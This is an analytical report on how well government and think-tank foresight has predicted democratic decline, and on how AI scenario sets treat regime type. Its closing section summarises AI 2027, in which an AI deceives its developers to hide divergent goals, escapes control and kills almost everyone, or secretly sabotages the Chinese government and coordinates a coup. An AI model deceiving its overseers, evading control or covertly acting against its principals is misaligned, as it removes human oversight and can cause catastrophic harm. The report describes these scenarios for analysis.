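Several of the claims that the Council made in 2021 can already be compared with data up to the end of 2025.

| Claim in Global Trends 2040 | Evidence so far | Provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High risk that democracy keeps eroding for at least another decade | 41% of people live in countries where democracy is declining, up from the 34% the Council cited for 2020 (Nord and colleagues) | On course at the halfway point |
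| The recent losses may be a temporary setback | 5% of people live in countries that are becoming more democratic, against 4% for 2020 | No sign of a recovery yet |
| Autocracies can look stable and then fall suddenly | Rulers fell in Syria and Bangladesh in 2024, but neither country was a democracy at the end of 2025 | Right about rulers, less so about regimes |
| China completes its crackdown on Hong Kong in 2022 (Renaissance of Democracies) | Since 2021 only candidates vetted as "patriots" have been able to stand for election there | Broadly right |
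| Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria fully embrace democracy by the mid-2030s (same scenario) | Brazil has partly recovered, Nigeria is a borderline democracy, India is an autocracy, and Indonesia has recently become a borderline one | Not yet due, and mostly off course |

The claim about erosion is the most important of these, and more than one source supports it. Freedom House found that 54 countries became less free in 2025 and 35 became freer, the twentieth year in a row in which declines outnumbered gains. Its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that 21% of people live in countries rated Free, down from 46% two decades earlier.

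However, the forecast was not difficult, because Freedom House had already recorded fifteen years of decline by the end of 2020, and extending that trend would have given the same result. "High risk" could mean a probability of 60% or 95%, so it is impossible to say how much credit the Council deserves. V-Dem recalculates its whole data set every year, so the figures of 34% and 41% are not strictly comparable.

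The size of the decline depends on how countries are weighted. For the average country, democracy is back to its 1995 level. For the average person, it is back to its 1978 level, 30% below its peak. If countries are weighted by the size of their economies, democracy is at its lowest in more than 50 years. Most of the difference comes from large countries. Our World in Data calculates that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India alone has 1.4 billion people.

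The number of democracies has fallen less, from a peak of 95 in 2016 to 87 in 2025. Over a similar period, many autocracies became harsher. Nord and colleagues count 35 closed autocracies in 2025, up from 22 in 2019.

Freedom House's figures also suggest that forecasters should have looked at the Partly Free countries, which were much less stable than the Free ones. Of the 87 countries rated Free in 2005, 76 were still Free twenty years later. Of the 59 rated Partly Free, 19 dropped to Not Free and 9 rose to Free and stayed there. In the early 2000s many observers had expected these mixed regimes to move towards democracy.

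The United States is the biggest surprise in the data. Its rank on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 20th to 51st in 2025, according to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year*, a summary of V-Dem's findings.

### The argument over probabilities

The best-known criticism of the series is *Trending Upward*, which Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock published in *Foreign Policy* in 2012, shortly before Global Trends 2030 appeared. They objected that the Council wrote that things "could" or "may" happen instead of giving probabilities. Such statements can't turn out to be wrong, and policymakers can't use them to decide how much to prepare. Horowitz and Tetlock also thought that the Council tended to treat "the conventional wisdom of the present as the blueprint for the future" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030*).

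The record on democracy partly supports them. The Council expected a weak Russian state when Russia was weak, political liberalisation after the Arab uprisings, and a populist threat just after the populist victories of 2016. The 2004 and 2008 editions are the exceptions.

Tetlock had reason to worry about experts whose forecasts are never scored. In a 20-year study, he collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, who did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended existing trends. When they said they were 80 or 90% sure, they were often right only 60 or 70% of the time. Accuracy also fell sharply for predictions more than a year ahead, and Global Trends looks fifteen to twenty years ahead. This is also a problem for Horowitz and Tetlock's proposal, since even a precise probability for 2040 may be uninformative.

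The Council's defence is that it never meant to predict. *Global Trends 2030* called prediction "an impossible feat" and offered a framework for thinking about possible futures. Burrows explains that in the mid-1990s, with American leadership assured, the Council thought it enough to describe trends. A decade later it had concluded that change was the norm and that scenarios should be the core of the report. Horowitz and Tetlock accepted part of this defence. In a passage quoted in *analyzing the future* (2012), a blog post about their article, they say that the exercise is worthwhile even if it barely improves our knowledge of the future, because it brings in outsiders and makes policymakers think about long-term trends.

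The defence works for the scenarios but not for all of the text around them. Global Trends 2030 opens by stating flatly that no country will be a hegemonic power by 2030, which is a prediction despite the disclaimer a few lines earlier.

Treverton tried a different solution in the 2017 edition. He recalls in *Writing Intelligible Intelligence* (2019) that he banned the word "probably" and told his authors to write "will" for anything likely and "won't" for anything unlikely. He wanted the Council's mistakes to be obvious so that people could ask why it had made them. The rule makes errors easier to find, but it gives a development with a 55% chance the same wording as one with a 95% chance, so nobody can check whether the authors were overconfident.

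In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose combining the two approaches by writing several plausible futures and then having forecasters estimate probabilities for them. But CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that ran a forecasting project of this kind, quotes Tetlock and two co-authors as saying that questions specific enough to settle can't be the "big" ones. For example, "Will American democracy survive?" is too vague to score, but forecasters could be scored on "Will V-Dem class the United States as an autocracy for 2028?" A series of such specific questions would show which scenario the world was moving towards.

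### A statistical forecast for comparison

While the Council was writing scenarios, the Political Instability Task Force, a panel of academics funded by the CIA, was making forecasts that could be proved wrong. Several of its members published their model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone and colleagues, 2010). They wanted to identify, two years ahead, the countries that would have a civil war or an abrupt collapse of democratic government. Using data for 1955 to 2003, they compared each country that was about to become unstable with three that stayed stable, and looked for the variables that best distinguished the two groups.

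After testing many candidates, they needed only four: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in several neighbouring countries, and state-led discrimination against a minority. Regime type was the most powerful. Goldstone and colleagues didn't use Polity's overall score. They used its components to sort regimes into five categories:

- full autocracies
- partial autocracies
- partial democracies with factionalism
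- partial democracies without factionalism
- full democracies

Factionalism here means that rival groups compete for control of the state to favour their own members at everyone else's expense. Partial democracies with factionalism had by far the highest odds of instability, more than thirty times those of full autocracies, which Polity's overall score would not have shown.

The model classified over 80% of cases correctly. Goldstone and colleagues also tested it on the years 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data for each forecast. Most of the countries that became unstable were in the fifth of countries that the model had ranked most at risk.

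These results are less useful to a government than they sound, because instability is rare. Suppose that three of 160 countries are about to become unstable, and that the model correctly classifies 80% of those countries and 80% of the rest. It will catch two or three of the three and raise about 31 false alarms. The model works well for choosing which countries an analyst should watch, but most of the countries it flags will stay stable.

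James Vreeland pointed out in 2008 that Polity's definition of factional politics refers partly to political violence. If coders call a country factional because its groups are already fighting, regime type will seem to predict a war that has in effect begun. *The Future Is a Moving Target* (2020), by Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, retested Goldstone and colleagues' model on later years. It found that the model's accuracy had peaked in the period used for the original test, and that the model performed relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which began in autocracies, explained only part of the decline. The paper concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

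The task force's model stopped working, and other rules about regimes drawn from past data may also fail when applied to 2040. But because the model made definite forecasts, other researchers could discover when it had stopped working, which was an advantage the task force had over the Council. The model covers sudden breakdowns, so it does not count a slow erosion like Hungary's, in which an elected government weakens the courts and the press over a decade, as an onset of instability.

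### How the series ended

On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation of her office (ODNI). According to the press release (ODNI, 2025), the aims were to cut the office's size by more than 40%, save over $700 million a year and end the politicisation of intelligence. The units she abolished included the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the Council that wrote Global Trends. She also rejected the draft of the 2025 edition.

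ODNI's *Fact Sheet* gives two reasons. It accuses members of a "deep state" of using the group to push a partisan agenda, and it states that the draft broke professional standards of analysis to promote a political agenda contrary to all of the president's national security priorities. Breaking those standards would be a serious fault, but the fact sheet gives no examples, and ODNI did not release the draft with it. Conflict with the president's priorities is not an analytical fault, because a report on the next twenty years can conflict with them and still be accurate.

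Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence analyst, replied in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, published in The National Interest, that the accusations were nonsensical to anyone who knew the series. He argued that hardly any other intelligence product is so far removed from current policy debates, because the series looks far ahead and identifies problems without proposing solutions. He also credited earlier editions with foreseeing the possibility of pandemics and increased migration.

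Pillar is right about the published editions, which avoid recommendations. But his argument doesn't show what was in the unpublished draft, and a long time horizon protects a report from political conflict less than he suggests. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials told The New York Times that the material on climate had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, even though climate change is a long-term problem. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the series had ever had a political agenda.

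### Can a government treat its own regime as uncertain?

Over the years the Council became more willing to question American power. The 2004 edition had a scenario in which a president faces a public tired of policing the world. Burrows recalls that "multipolarity" and the relative decline of the United States were taboo subjects until he and his colleagues "snuck them into" the 2008 edition. The Council gave the American role in the world its own chapter in 2012, after complaints, especially from foreign readers, that earlier editions had neglected the subject.

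All of this concerns what the United States can or will do abroad. The Council never built a scenario on Americans losing the ability to remove their rulers in fair elections. In 2017 and 2021 it described threats to democracy in general, but left readers to apply them to the United States.

*The US Intelligence Community's New Year Wish*, an essay republished in The Nation, blames a lack of imagination, arguing that people paid to protect what exists are badly equipped to imagine anything else. Burrows's account suggests instead that he and his colleagues had no trouble imagining American decline but struggled to get it into print. Treverton is a similar case. In 2021, several years after he left the Council, he wrote that gridlock in Washington could continue "to the point of civic conflict, even civil war".

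The law is another obstacle because it strictly limits the domestic work of US intelligence agencies, which exist to study foreign countries. Barbara Walter, a political scientist who served on the Political Instability Task Force, has said that it never discussed the United States because the CIA may not monitor its own country. The Center for Systemic Peace's rating of the United States for 2025 combines competitive elections with factional politics, which would make the country a partial democracy with factionalism under the task force's categories. Its low infant mortality reduces the overall risk of instability, and the rating is open to doubt, but an analyst who found the same profile abroad would want to look more closely.

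A president's appointee can also close the office that writes the report, as Gabbard did. Only an unusually secure official would tell an incoming president that one of the main uncertainties of the next twenty years is whether presidents will still leave office when they lose an election. The Council could have commissioned that analysis from outside, as it did with the review of its own record in 2012. Otherwise the work falls to universities and think tanks, preferably ones that don't depend on the government they are assessing.

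## How do other foresight exercises treat regime type?

The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, treats its own country's future as uncertain. Every year it asks foreign-policy experts what they expect of the next decade, including which large powers might break up through revolution, civil war or political disintegration. In its latest survey, about one respondent in eight expected this of the United States (22% of those from the Global South and 10% of the others).

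### The Atlantic Council's surveys

The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* (2025) reports answers from 357 people surveyed in late 2024, just after the US elections. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 447 people surveyed a year later. The Council draws its respondents from its own networks.

| Share of respondents who expect that, within ten years | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
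|---|---|---|
| the "democratic recession" will deepen into a "democratic depression" | Just under half | 44% |
| there will be a "democratic renaissance" | 17% | 24% |
| AI will on balance have been good for global affairs | 58% | 56% |
| the world will be worse off | 62% | 63% |

In these surveys, the Council treats regime type as an outcome and covers blocs separately, naming them after the countries that lead them rather than their regime types. In the earlier survey, 47% of respondents expected the world to be largely divided into US-aligned and China-aligned blocs by 2035. In the later one, about nine in ten expected the United States and China to compete for supremacy, either through such blocs or in a world with several centres of power.

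The percentages are shares of experts, not probabilities. If 44% of experts expect a democratic depression, the chance of one could be much higher or lower than 44%. "Depression" also has no agreed threshold.

The share of respondents expecting a democratic renaissance rose from 17% to 24% during 2025, the year the American score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell sharply. The samples were not random, so the change may only reflect a difference in who answered, although it is larger than chance would usually produce in two random samples of this size.

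The sample for the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* included 231 Americans, four Indians, one Chinese citizen and no Russians. The earlier sample had 195 Americans, two Indians, one Russian and no Chinese citizens. People from the largest autocracies therefore had almost no influence on the forecasts about the future of autocracy.

About three quarters of the later respondents were men, and a similar share were over 50. In the earlier survey, 54% of women and 44% of men expected a democratic depression, so equal numbers of men and women would probably have raised the overall figure by only two or three points. Nationality may matter more. In the later survey, 76% of respondents from the Global South expected China to be the leading economic power in 2036, compared with 54% of other respondents. The Global South group was also unbalanced, with more than half from Latin America and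 the Caribbean.

### Did anyone compare the answers on AI and democracy?

Aylward and colleagues report that 58% of survey respondents think artificial general intelligence will exist by 2036. The survey defined it as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task". It would be useful to know whether these respondents expect more democracy or less.

The Council could find out, because it has each respondent's answers to both questions. It compared answers this way for international institutions. Among those who expect a democratic depression, 77% think the United Nations will lose influence, compared with 60% of those who expect a renaissance. For the World Trade Organization, the figures are 71% and 48%. But neither edition's discussion of democracy mentions AI.

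The published totals don't show how the answers overlap. If 58% expect artificial general intelligence and 44% expect a depression, the share who expect both could be anything from 2% to 44%. Nearly everyone who foresees a depression might doubt that such AI will exist, or all of them might expect it.

Since 56% of respondents expect AI to be good for global affairs and 63% expect a worse world, at least 19% must expect both. They seem to think that AI will help but that other forces can outweigh its benefits.

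The Council's technology staff disagree about who will benefit from AI. In interviews for *Global Foresight 2036*, Trey Herr compared AI to the personal computer, which gave individuals a power that had belonged to institutions. Emerson Brooking worried that the most capable systems would be so expensive that very few people could use them. How AI will distribute power bears directly on regime type, and a future survey could ask respondents about it.

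### Three stories about 2035

*Global Foresight 2025* also contains three scenarios by the Council's foresight fellows. In "The reluctant international order", existing international institutions survive because governments think they would lose too much by abandoning them. Neither China nor the United States wants a war, and both cooperate where their interests overlap. In this scenario, regime type mostly describes countries rather than explaining what they do.

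Regime type matters more in "China ascendant". China takes control of Taiwan without a war, using sabotage, propaganda and covert influence to shift Taiwan's domestic politics until its government accepts a settlement in 2030. The plan depends partly on Taiwan being a democracy. If a closed autocracy ruled the island, China would have to win over a few leaders, and influencing the public would achieve much less.

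The same story contradicts the Renaissance of Democracies scenario in Global Trends 2040, where repression drives China's innovators abroad. In the Atlantic Council's story, the Communist Party keeps political control but rewards entrepreneurs, and China's economy recovers, while the American economy stagnates because of "dysfunctional politics". The Atlantic Council does not say whether democracy itself or its erosion causes that dysfunction, so the scenario gives little evidence about which regime type performs better.

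In "Climate of fear", hundreds of millions of people migrate to escape climate damage, and governments of all kinds build walls to keep them out. India's government says it fortifies its borders because voters want it to. Autocracies do the same without asking voters, so regime type affects how governments justify the policy more than the policy itself.

AI has a small part in these stories. In the first, a doomsday cult uses it in 2029 to help develop a deadlier strain of smallpox. Intelligence services stop the cult, and governments set up an agency for AI and biology whose members also include technology companies and scientific bodies. In the third, data centres add to the demand for energy. Both stories would still make sense with weaker AI, since the cult could have made a weapon another way and energy demand has many other causes. A year later, most of the Council's respondents expected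 AI powerful enough to make such small roles implausible.

### A model that calculates democracy

International Futures is a computer model that projects population, education, energy, economic growth and politics for individual countries, often to the middle of the century or beyond. The Frederick S. Pardee Center at the University of Denver maintains it. The model gives each country a democracy score on a 20-point version of Polity's scale, where 10 corresponds to Polity's 0. Hughes and Solórzano (2014), in *IFs Governance and Socio-Cultural Model Documentation*, give this basic formula:

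*Democracy = 13.4 + 11.4 × women's empowerment − 9.73 × youth share − 0.232 × energy exports*

Women's empowerment is a United Nations index on which values below 1 mean women are at a disadvantage. The youth share is the fraction of adults who are 15 to 29. Energy exports are expressed relative to GDP, apparently in percent, because they would have almost no effect as a fraction.

Income does not appear in the formula. According to the Pardee Center's *Inclusiveness*, a page of the model's online help, it enters through women's empowerment, which depends on income per head, women's schooling and the youth share. Substituting one equation into the other shows how much each input matters:

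| Change in a country | Effect on its democracy score |
|---|---|
| Income per head rises from $10,000 to $30,000 | +0.8 |
| The average woman has one more year of schooling | +0.3 |
| The youth share falls by 10 percentage points | +1.5 |
| Energy exports rise from nothing to 30% of GDP | −7.0 |

Hughes and Solórzano chose the inputs by how well each fitted the data. Schooling predicted democracy better than income did, and women's empowerment did slightly better than schooling. All three tend to rise together, so a good fit doesn't show which of them, if any, makes a country democratic.

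The formula gives a score of 18.6, which indicates a secure democracy, to a country with an income of $20,000 per head, eight years of schooling for the average woman, a youth share of one fifth and no energy exports. These are roughly China's figures, but China's actual score is about 3. Hughes and Solórzano call such a gap a democratic deficit, the term Global Trends 2030 used for China and the Gulf states.

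The model starts each country at its real score and moves it gradually towards the formula's value over a period the user chooses. If that period is a hundred years and the gap closes evenly, China's score would rise by about four points in the first 25 years, without any event to explain it.

This design makes most projections optimistic, because the formula's value rises as countries grow richer, better educated and older. A country's score falls mainly if it began above that value or if its energy exports grow. The formula has no variable for an elected leader taking control of the courts.

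The model can add worldwide waves of democratisation, which raise scores by up to six points from trough to peak. Their size depends partly on how strongly the United States promotes democracy. Hughes and Solórzano had no basis for predicting American policy, so they switched the waves off in the standard projection. They also switched off the influence of large neighbours such as Brazil or Russia, because the statistical results were inconsistent. In their historical data, downward swings were only a third as large as upward ones, and rich countries seemed unaffected by either. Democratic erosion in Hungary and the United States has since made that last finding doubtful.

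### How accurate is the model?

Hughes and Solórzano tested the model by starting it in 1960 and comparing its results for 2010 with Polity's data. They measured the fit with R-squared, which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 when the projections explain almost none of the differences. It was 0.69 for whole regions but only 0.09 for individual countries. Errors for different countries in a region can cancel out, which makes the regional projections look much more accurate. Hughes and Solórzano had also entered the historical wave of democratisation by hand, which gave the model some help in matching the data.

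The projected scores were too high for Qatar, Singapore, Cuba and Belarus, and too low for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Bangladesh. The model also missed the large rise in democracy in Africa in the 1990s. Hughes and Solórzano acknowledge these errors, and the Pardee Center's *Equations* repeats their warning that the model is unlikely to predict when a country will move towards or away from democracy.

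The deficits may be more useful than the projected scores. Before the Arab uprisings of 2011, researchers using the model had found exceptionally large deficits in the Middle East and North Africa. These deficits were a good sign of pressure for change, but most of the region's autocracies survived that pressure.

The result also depends on which measure of democracy the user picks. International Futures calculates a second score, based on Freedom House's ratings, in which income matters more. If a country's income per head doubles from $5,000 to $10,000, its democracy score rises by 0.2 points on a 20-point scale, and its freedom score rises by 1.2 points on a 14-point scale. The Pardee Center's *Socio-political Equations* cites Przeworski and Limongi as background on the link between income and democracy. They distinguish between becoming a democracy and remaining one, but a smooth curve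 that makes every country freer as it grows richer can't represent that distinction.

Neither score has a term for technology. Unless the user changes the result by hand, AI can affect the scores only through income, schooling, the age of the population or energy exports. If AI made a country much richer, the model would make it somewhat more democratic regardless of who owned the AI, but cheaper surveillance would not change either score.

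### What is democracy worth to Ethiopia?

International Futures also treats regime type as a cause. A higher democracy score slightly reduces corruption. The score affects the risk of civil war too, which is highest for countries in the middle of the scale. This agrees with the Political Instability Task Force's finding about partial democracies.

Jakkie Cilliers, of the Institute for Security Studies (ISS) in South Africa, used the model to estimate what democracy could contribute to Ethiopia's economy. Cilliers (2016) compared the country's current path with a democratic regression and with a new wave of democratisation:

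| Ethiopia in 2043 | Regression | Current path | Democratic wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy (2015 dollars) | $316 billion | $326 billion | $361 billion |
| GDP per head | $4,030 | $4,110 | $4,410 |
| People in extreme poverty | 21.9 million | 21.1 million | 18.3 million |

Regime type is exogenous in this comparison. The democratic wave makes the economy 11% ($35 billion) larger than on the current path, which amounts to about 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year from 2016. The democratic regression makes it only 3% ($10 billion) smaller. This imbalance may have little to do with Ethiopia, since the loss is a little under a third of the gain and the model makes downward swings in democracy a third as large as upward ones.

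The Institute for Security Studies, whose African Futures website applies the model to the whole continent, describes its current path as the likely course of development if no major shocks occur. Ethiopia had such a shock soon afterwards, the civil war of 2020 to 2022. The differences in the table are small enough that a war could have a larger effect.

In *The future of democracy in Africa*, a longer study with projections to 2070, Cilliers argues that democracy contributes steadily to growth as countries become richer and more complex, but only if they have the main components of electoral democracy in practice. Many African countries hold elections while patronage decides who benefits from power. A scenario that only raises a country's democracy score assumes that this problem has been solved.

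### A view from the Global South

The Institute for Security Studies (ISS) reached a more sceptical conclusion when it looked beyond Africa in *State Futures in the Global South*, which explores how states could change over the next two decades. The study began with a methods workshop of 40 experts in March 2024, followed by a meeting on the Global North and four regional workshops with 7 to 19 participants each. The IDRC, a Canadian development agency, funded it, although the institute and most of the subject matter are from outside the Global North.

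The study does not divide the world by regime. It contrasts the Global North with seven regions of the Global South, which puts China, Russia, India, Brazil and the Gulf monarchies on the same side. Its four scenarios differ in world conditions:

- In the Growth World, states are dealmakers.
- In the Sustainable World, they build systems.
- In the Divided World, their authority fractures.
- In the World at War, regimes concentrate on survival.

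The ISS then compares how six World Bank governance indicators develop in each scenario. One of them, "voice and accountability", is a rough proxy for democracy, so regime type is an outcome of the scenarios. The other five cover stability, government effectiveness, regulation, the rule of law and corruption. The ISS scores each indicator separately, so it distinguishes regime type from state capacity more clearly than Global Trends 2040 does in its scenarios.

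The ISS also questions whether democracy is the right goal. It argues that many countries in the Global South want accountable government more than democracy as such, and that Western analysts wrongly treat liberal democracy as the end point of development. Its main evidence is that Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa score fairly well on voice and accountability but poorly on effectiveness, while East Asia has improved its effectiveness with much less political freedom. The ISS calls the pattern in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa "premature democratisation".

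The contrast depends partly on how the ISS grouped the countries. It placed Japan and South Korea, two democracies with very capable governments, in the Global North, so the East Asian average doesn't include them. The demand for accountability is also hard to separate from democracy, since elections are one of the main ways to hold a government to account. The ISS notes that this demand remains strong across Africa, Asia and Latin America.

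*Under pressure*, from the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), discusses the politics of technology more than the Atlantic Council's scenarios do. It lists digital control among the pressures on states, and warns that companies such as Amazon, Tencent, Meta and Huawei influence speech, data and public infrastructure faster than governments can regulate them. In its summary of the report, the ISS expects authority to spread from governments to other actors, which could make societies more resilient or more fragile. These pressures come from digital technology in general and don't depend on AI reaching any particular level of capability.

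The ISS also worked with International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, on a project imagining the long-term future of democracy in Southern Africa. International IDEA (2025) explains that the subregion has been Africa's strongest performer in many areas of democracy, but that inequality, poor public services and falling satisfaction make it unsafe to assume this will continue.

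The exercises compare as follows:

| Exercise | Method | Main role of regime type | What AI can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aylward and colleagues | Expert survey | Outcome | Global affairs and jobs, with no reported link to democracy |
| Atlantic Council, scenarios for 2035 | Three stories | Label, and a cause in Taiwan | Biological weapons and energy demand |
| Hughes and Solórzano | Computer model | Outcome, then cause | Democracy only indirectly, for example through income |
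| Cilliers | Scenarios run on the same model | Exogenous cause | Nothing specific to AI |
| Institute for Security Studies | Workshops, indicators and four scenarios | Outcome | State control and corporate power, as part of digital technology |

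## What do AI scenario builders take from geopolitical foresight?

Since 2023, several think tanks and research groups have written scenarios in which AI decides the outcome. Much of the politics in these scenarios resembles that of Global Trends 2040. Democracies form a coalition and pull ahead, a second cold war begins, or the world splits into rival blocs. The resemblance could lead a reader to think that AI researchers copied the National Intelligence Council, which published Global Trends 2040.

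However, similar scenarios can have separate origins, because people who write about the 2030s read the same news about the United States and China. To show that one set borrowed from another, we need a citation, a shared author or a statement about method. By that standard, the main sets of AI scenarios have borrowed methods from RAND, Shell and climate science, and a good deal from one another, but there is no such evidence that any of them borrowed from Global Trends.

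### An early British set

The UK Government Office for Science wrote one of the first sets of AI scenarios in 2023, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its five scenarios for 2030 range from "AI Disappoints" to "Unpredictable Advanced AI". They differ on five uncertainties: how capable AI is, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far states cooperate. The uncertainties do not include whether those states are democracies.

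The office used morphological analysis, in which an author lists the uncertain factors, gives each a few possible values and looks for combinations that make sense together. This takes more work than choosing two axes but leaves less out. The Centre for Future Generations later used the same method and cites the British scenarios in support.

### RAND's eight scenarios

RAND, an American research organisation, has advised the US government on defence since the 1940s. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) presents its first set of AI scenarios. The four scenarios differ in who controls AI: American companies, the US government, Chinese organisations, or an international partnership of governments and companies.

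Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers for *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. Many thought it would matter a great deal whether one actor led the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or several raced closely. This became the first axis of their scenarios, and the second is who gains power as a result of AGI.

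| | The US gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues treat regime type as one of several secondary variables and discuss it only where they think it matters. Two of the titles refer to it.

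In the scenario "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it faster and deny their rivals chips and data. The scenario assumes American technical leadership, steady investment, cooperation among allies, and AI that does what its developers intend. None of these conditions requires elections or a free press, so "democracies" is mostly a label for the coalition's members, and allied autocracies with the same chip factories could follow the same plan.

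In Authoritarian Advantage, regime type affects how well countries adopt AGI. Central control helps China introduce it quickly and manage the disruption. Automated surveillance lets China's rulers single out dissidents with almost perfect accuracy, and machines replace low-skilled workers. AGI also eases the "dictator's dilemma", in which subordinates tell a ruler what he wants to hear. An AI adviser could bring him bad news, although Pavel and colleagues simply assume that it would be truthful. Democracies may adopt AGI more slowly because of privacy laws, civil liberties and public consultation. But the United States in this scenario also suffers from disinformation, unemployment and expensive protectionism, which makes it harder to tell how much regime type matters. A World Adrift, the Global Trends scenario in which China outperforms the democracies, has the same problem.

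Pavel and colleagues designed the grid to show that centralisation is crucial in determining the outcome. But both rows contain all four outcomes, so the grid shows only that each outcome is conceivable at either level of centralisation. Support for a causal link has to come from the arguments within the scenarios. The grid also uses the outcome as an axis, which is unusual. In the classic method, the author sets two drivers and works out what follows, whereas here the author decides who wins before writing the scenario.

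Pavel and colleagues use assumption-based planning, a method from RAND itself that its researchers described in 1993. It identifies the assumptions a plan depends on and the signs that would show they were failing. The report cites no edition of Global Trends. It cites *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, only as an example of Cold War speculation that Soviet central planning might prove superior to markets.

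### The Centre for Future Generations' five

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) derived its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions. To sort the finished scenarios for readers, CFG's *The future of AI* condenses these questions into two variables: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI.

| Scenario | Main development | Two possible endings |
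|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits | A Bright Winter, Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate the market | The Agent Economy, Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | Licensed Utopia, Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | The United States and China launch rival state projects | Hot War, Multipolar World |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research | The Cognitive Revolution, Loss of Control |

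Domestic politics has a small place in this scheme. Before settling on the nine questions, the team considered a public backlash against AI and the result of the 2024 US presidential election. It thought the election could affect export controls, the release of AI models and the likelihood of a race with China. It did not list any effect on whether the United States would remain a democracy.

CFG's account of its method is the best evidence of borrowing from established foresight. The Centre for Future Generations names four models:

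- a RAND study from 2022, which linked new technologies to military crises
- Shell's energy scenarios of 2025, which combine narratives with numerical modelling
- the socio-economic pathways used in climate research, which include governance and inequality
- "What 2026 looks like", a story about AI that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021

The team also cites Norwegian security planning as a successful use of morphological analysis. Neither its text nor its endnotes mention Global Trends.

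Some of the political content came from experts who reviewed drafts. The team had assumed that a government-backed arms race would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that the rivals might act more cautiously and remain divided for a long time, so the team wrote a second ending, Multipolar World. This ending resembles Competitive Coexistence, a scenario in which China and the United States compete without going to war, but according to CFG's own records, it came from the reviewers' suggestion.

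### Canada's national security scenarios

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. In the report that CIGI published in 2026, Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, combine three variables:

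- Capability follows one of five paths, from a stall to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability.
- People either can or cannot reliably control the AI.
- The leading developers are many, two or one.

These values allow 30 combinations, of which the workshop considered five. In AI Stall, progress stops near today's level. In Precarious Precipice, AI is powerful but just short of AGI. Hypercompetition has two or more controllable superintelligences, and Hyperpower has one. In Rogue Superintelligence, people have built superintelligence but nobody controls it.

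Cass-Beggs and da Mota list "political context" among the variables they mostly left out, but their argument depends on it. They warn of "global tyranny" if a single unconstrained actor controls superintelligence. They also think a state or international body would be more likely than a company to use AI for the general good, "provided adequate checks and balances". This condition is close to the liberal component of V-Dem's index. Hyperpower could be a tyranny or a well-supervised public project, depending on whether those checks are in place, which none of the three variables measures.

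Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend safeguards within companies to keep a chief executive and a few allies from taking control of the AI. They also recommend safeguards within countries against a political or military faction, and global safeguards against a single dominant country.

### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* without scenario axes. They started from the present and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They later added a more hopeful branch. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

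AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China's government intervenes first, in mid-2026. Chinese companies are short of chips and falling behind, so the government brings them into one national effort and concentrates computing power at a secure site. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's best models. The US government tightens OpenBrain's security and becomes increasingly involved, but it doesn't nationalise the company. By the autumn, a small committee of company leaders and officials oversees the AI.

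In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers then discover that their latest AI has been lying to them, probably to hide that its goals differ from theirs. The news leaks and causes a public outcry. OpenBrain's leaders and senior defence officials have to choose between continuing and going back to a less capable model. China is only a few months behind, and the leaders and officials would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

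If they continue, AI eventually escapes the control of both governments and kills almost everyone, so regime type doesn't affect the outcome. If they slow down, they build a superintelligence that obeys the committee, and it reaches a deal with its Chinese counterpart. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread through China. The Communist Party tries to suppress them, but its own AI sabotages the attempt, and a bloodless coup leads to free elections, as the American and Chinese AIs had planned for years.

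In *Global Trends 2030*, the National Intelligence Council expected rising incomes to lead to democratisation. *AI 2027* introduces a new cause, with the Chinese Communist Party falling because it depends on an AI that isn't loyal to it. The protesters matter less than in an ordinary revolution, since the AIs determine whether the protests succeed.

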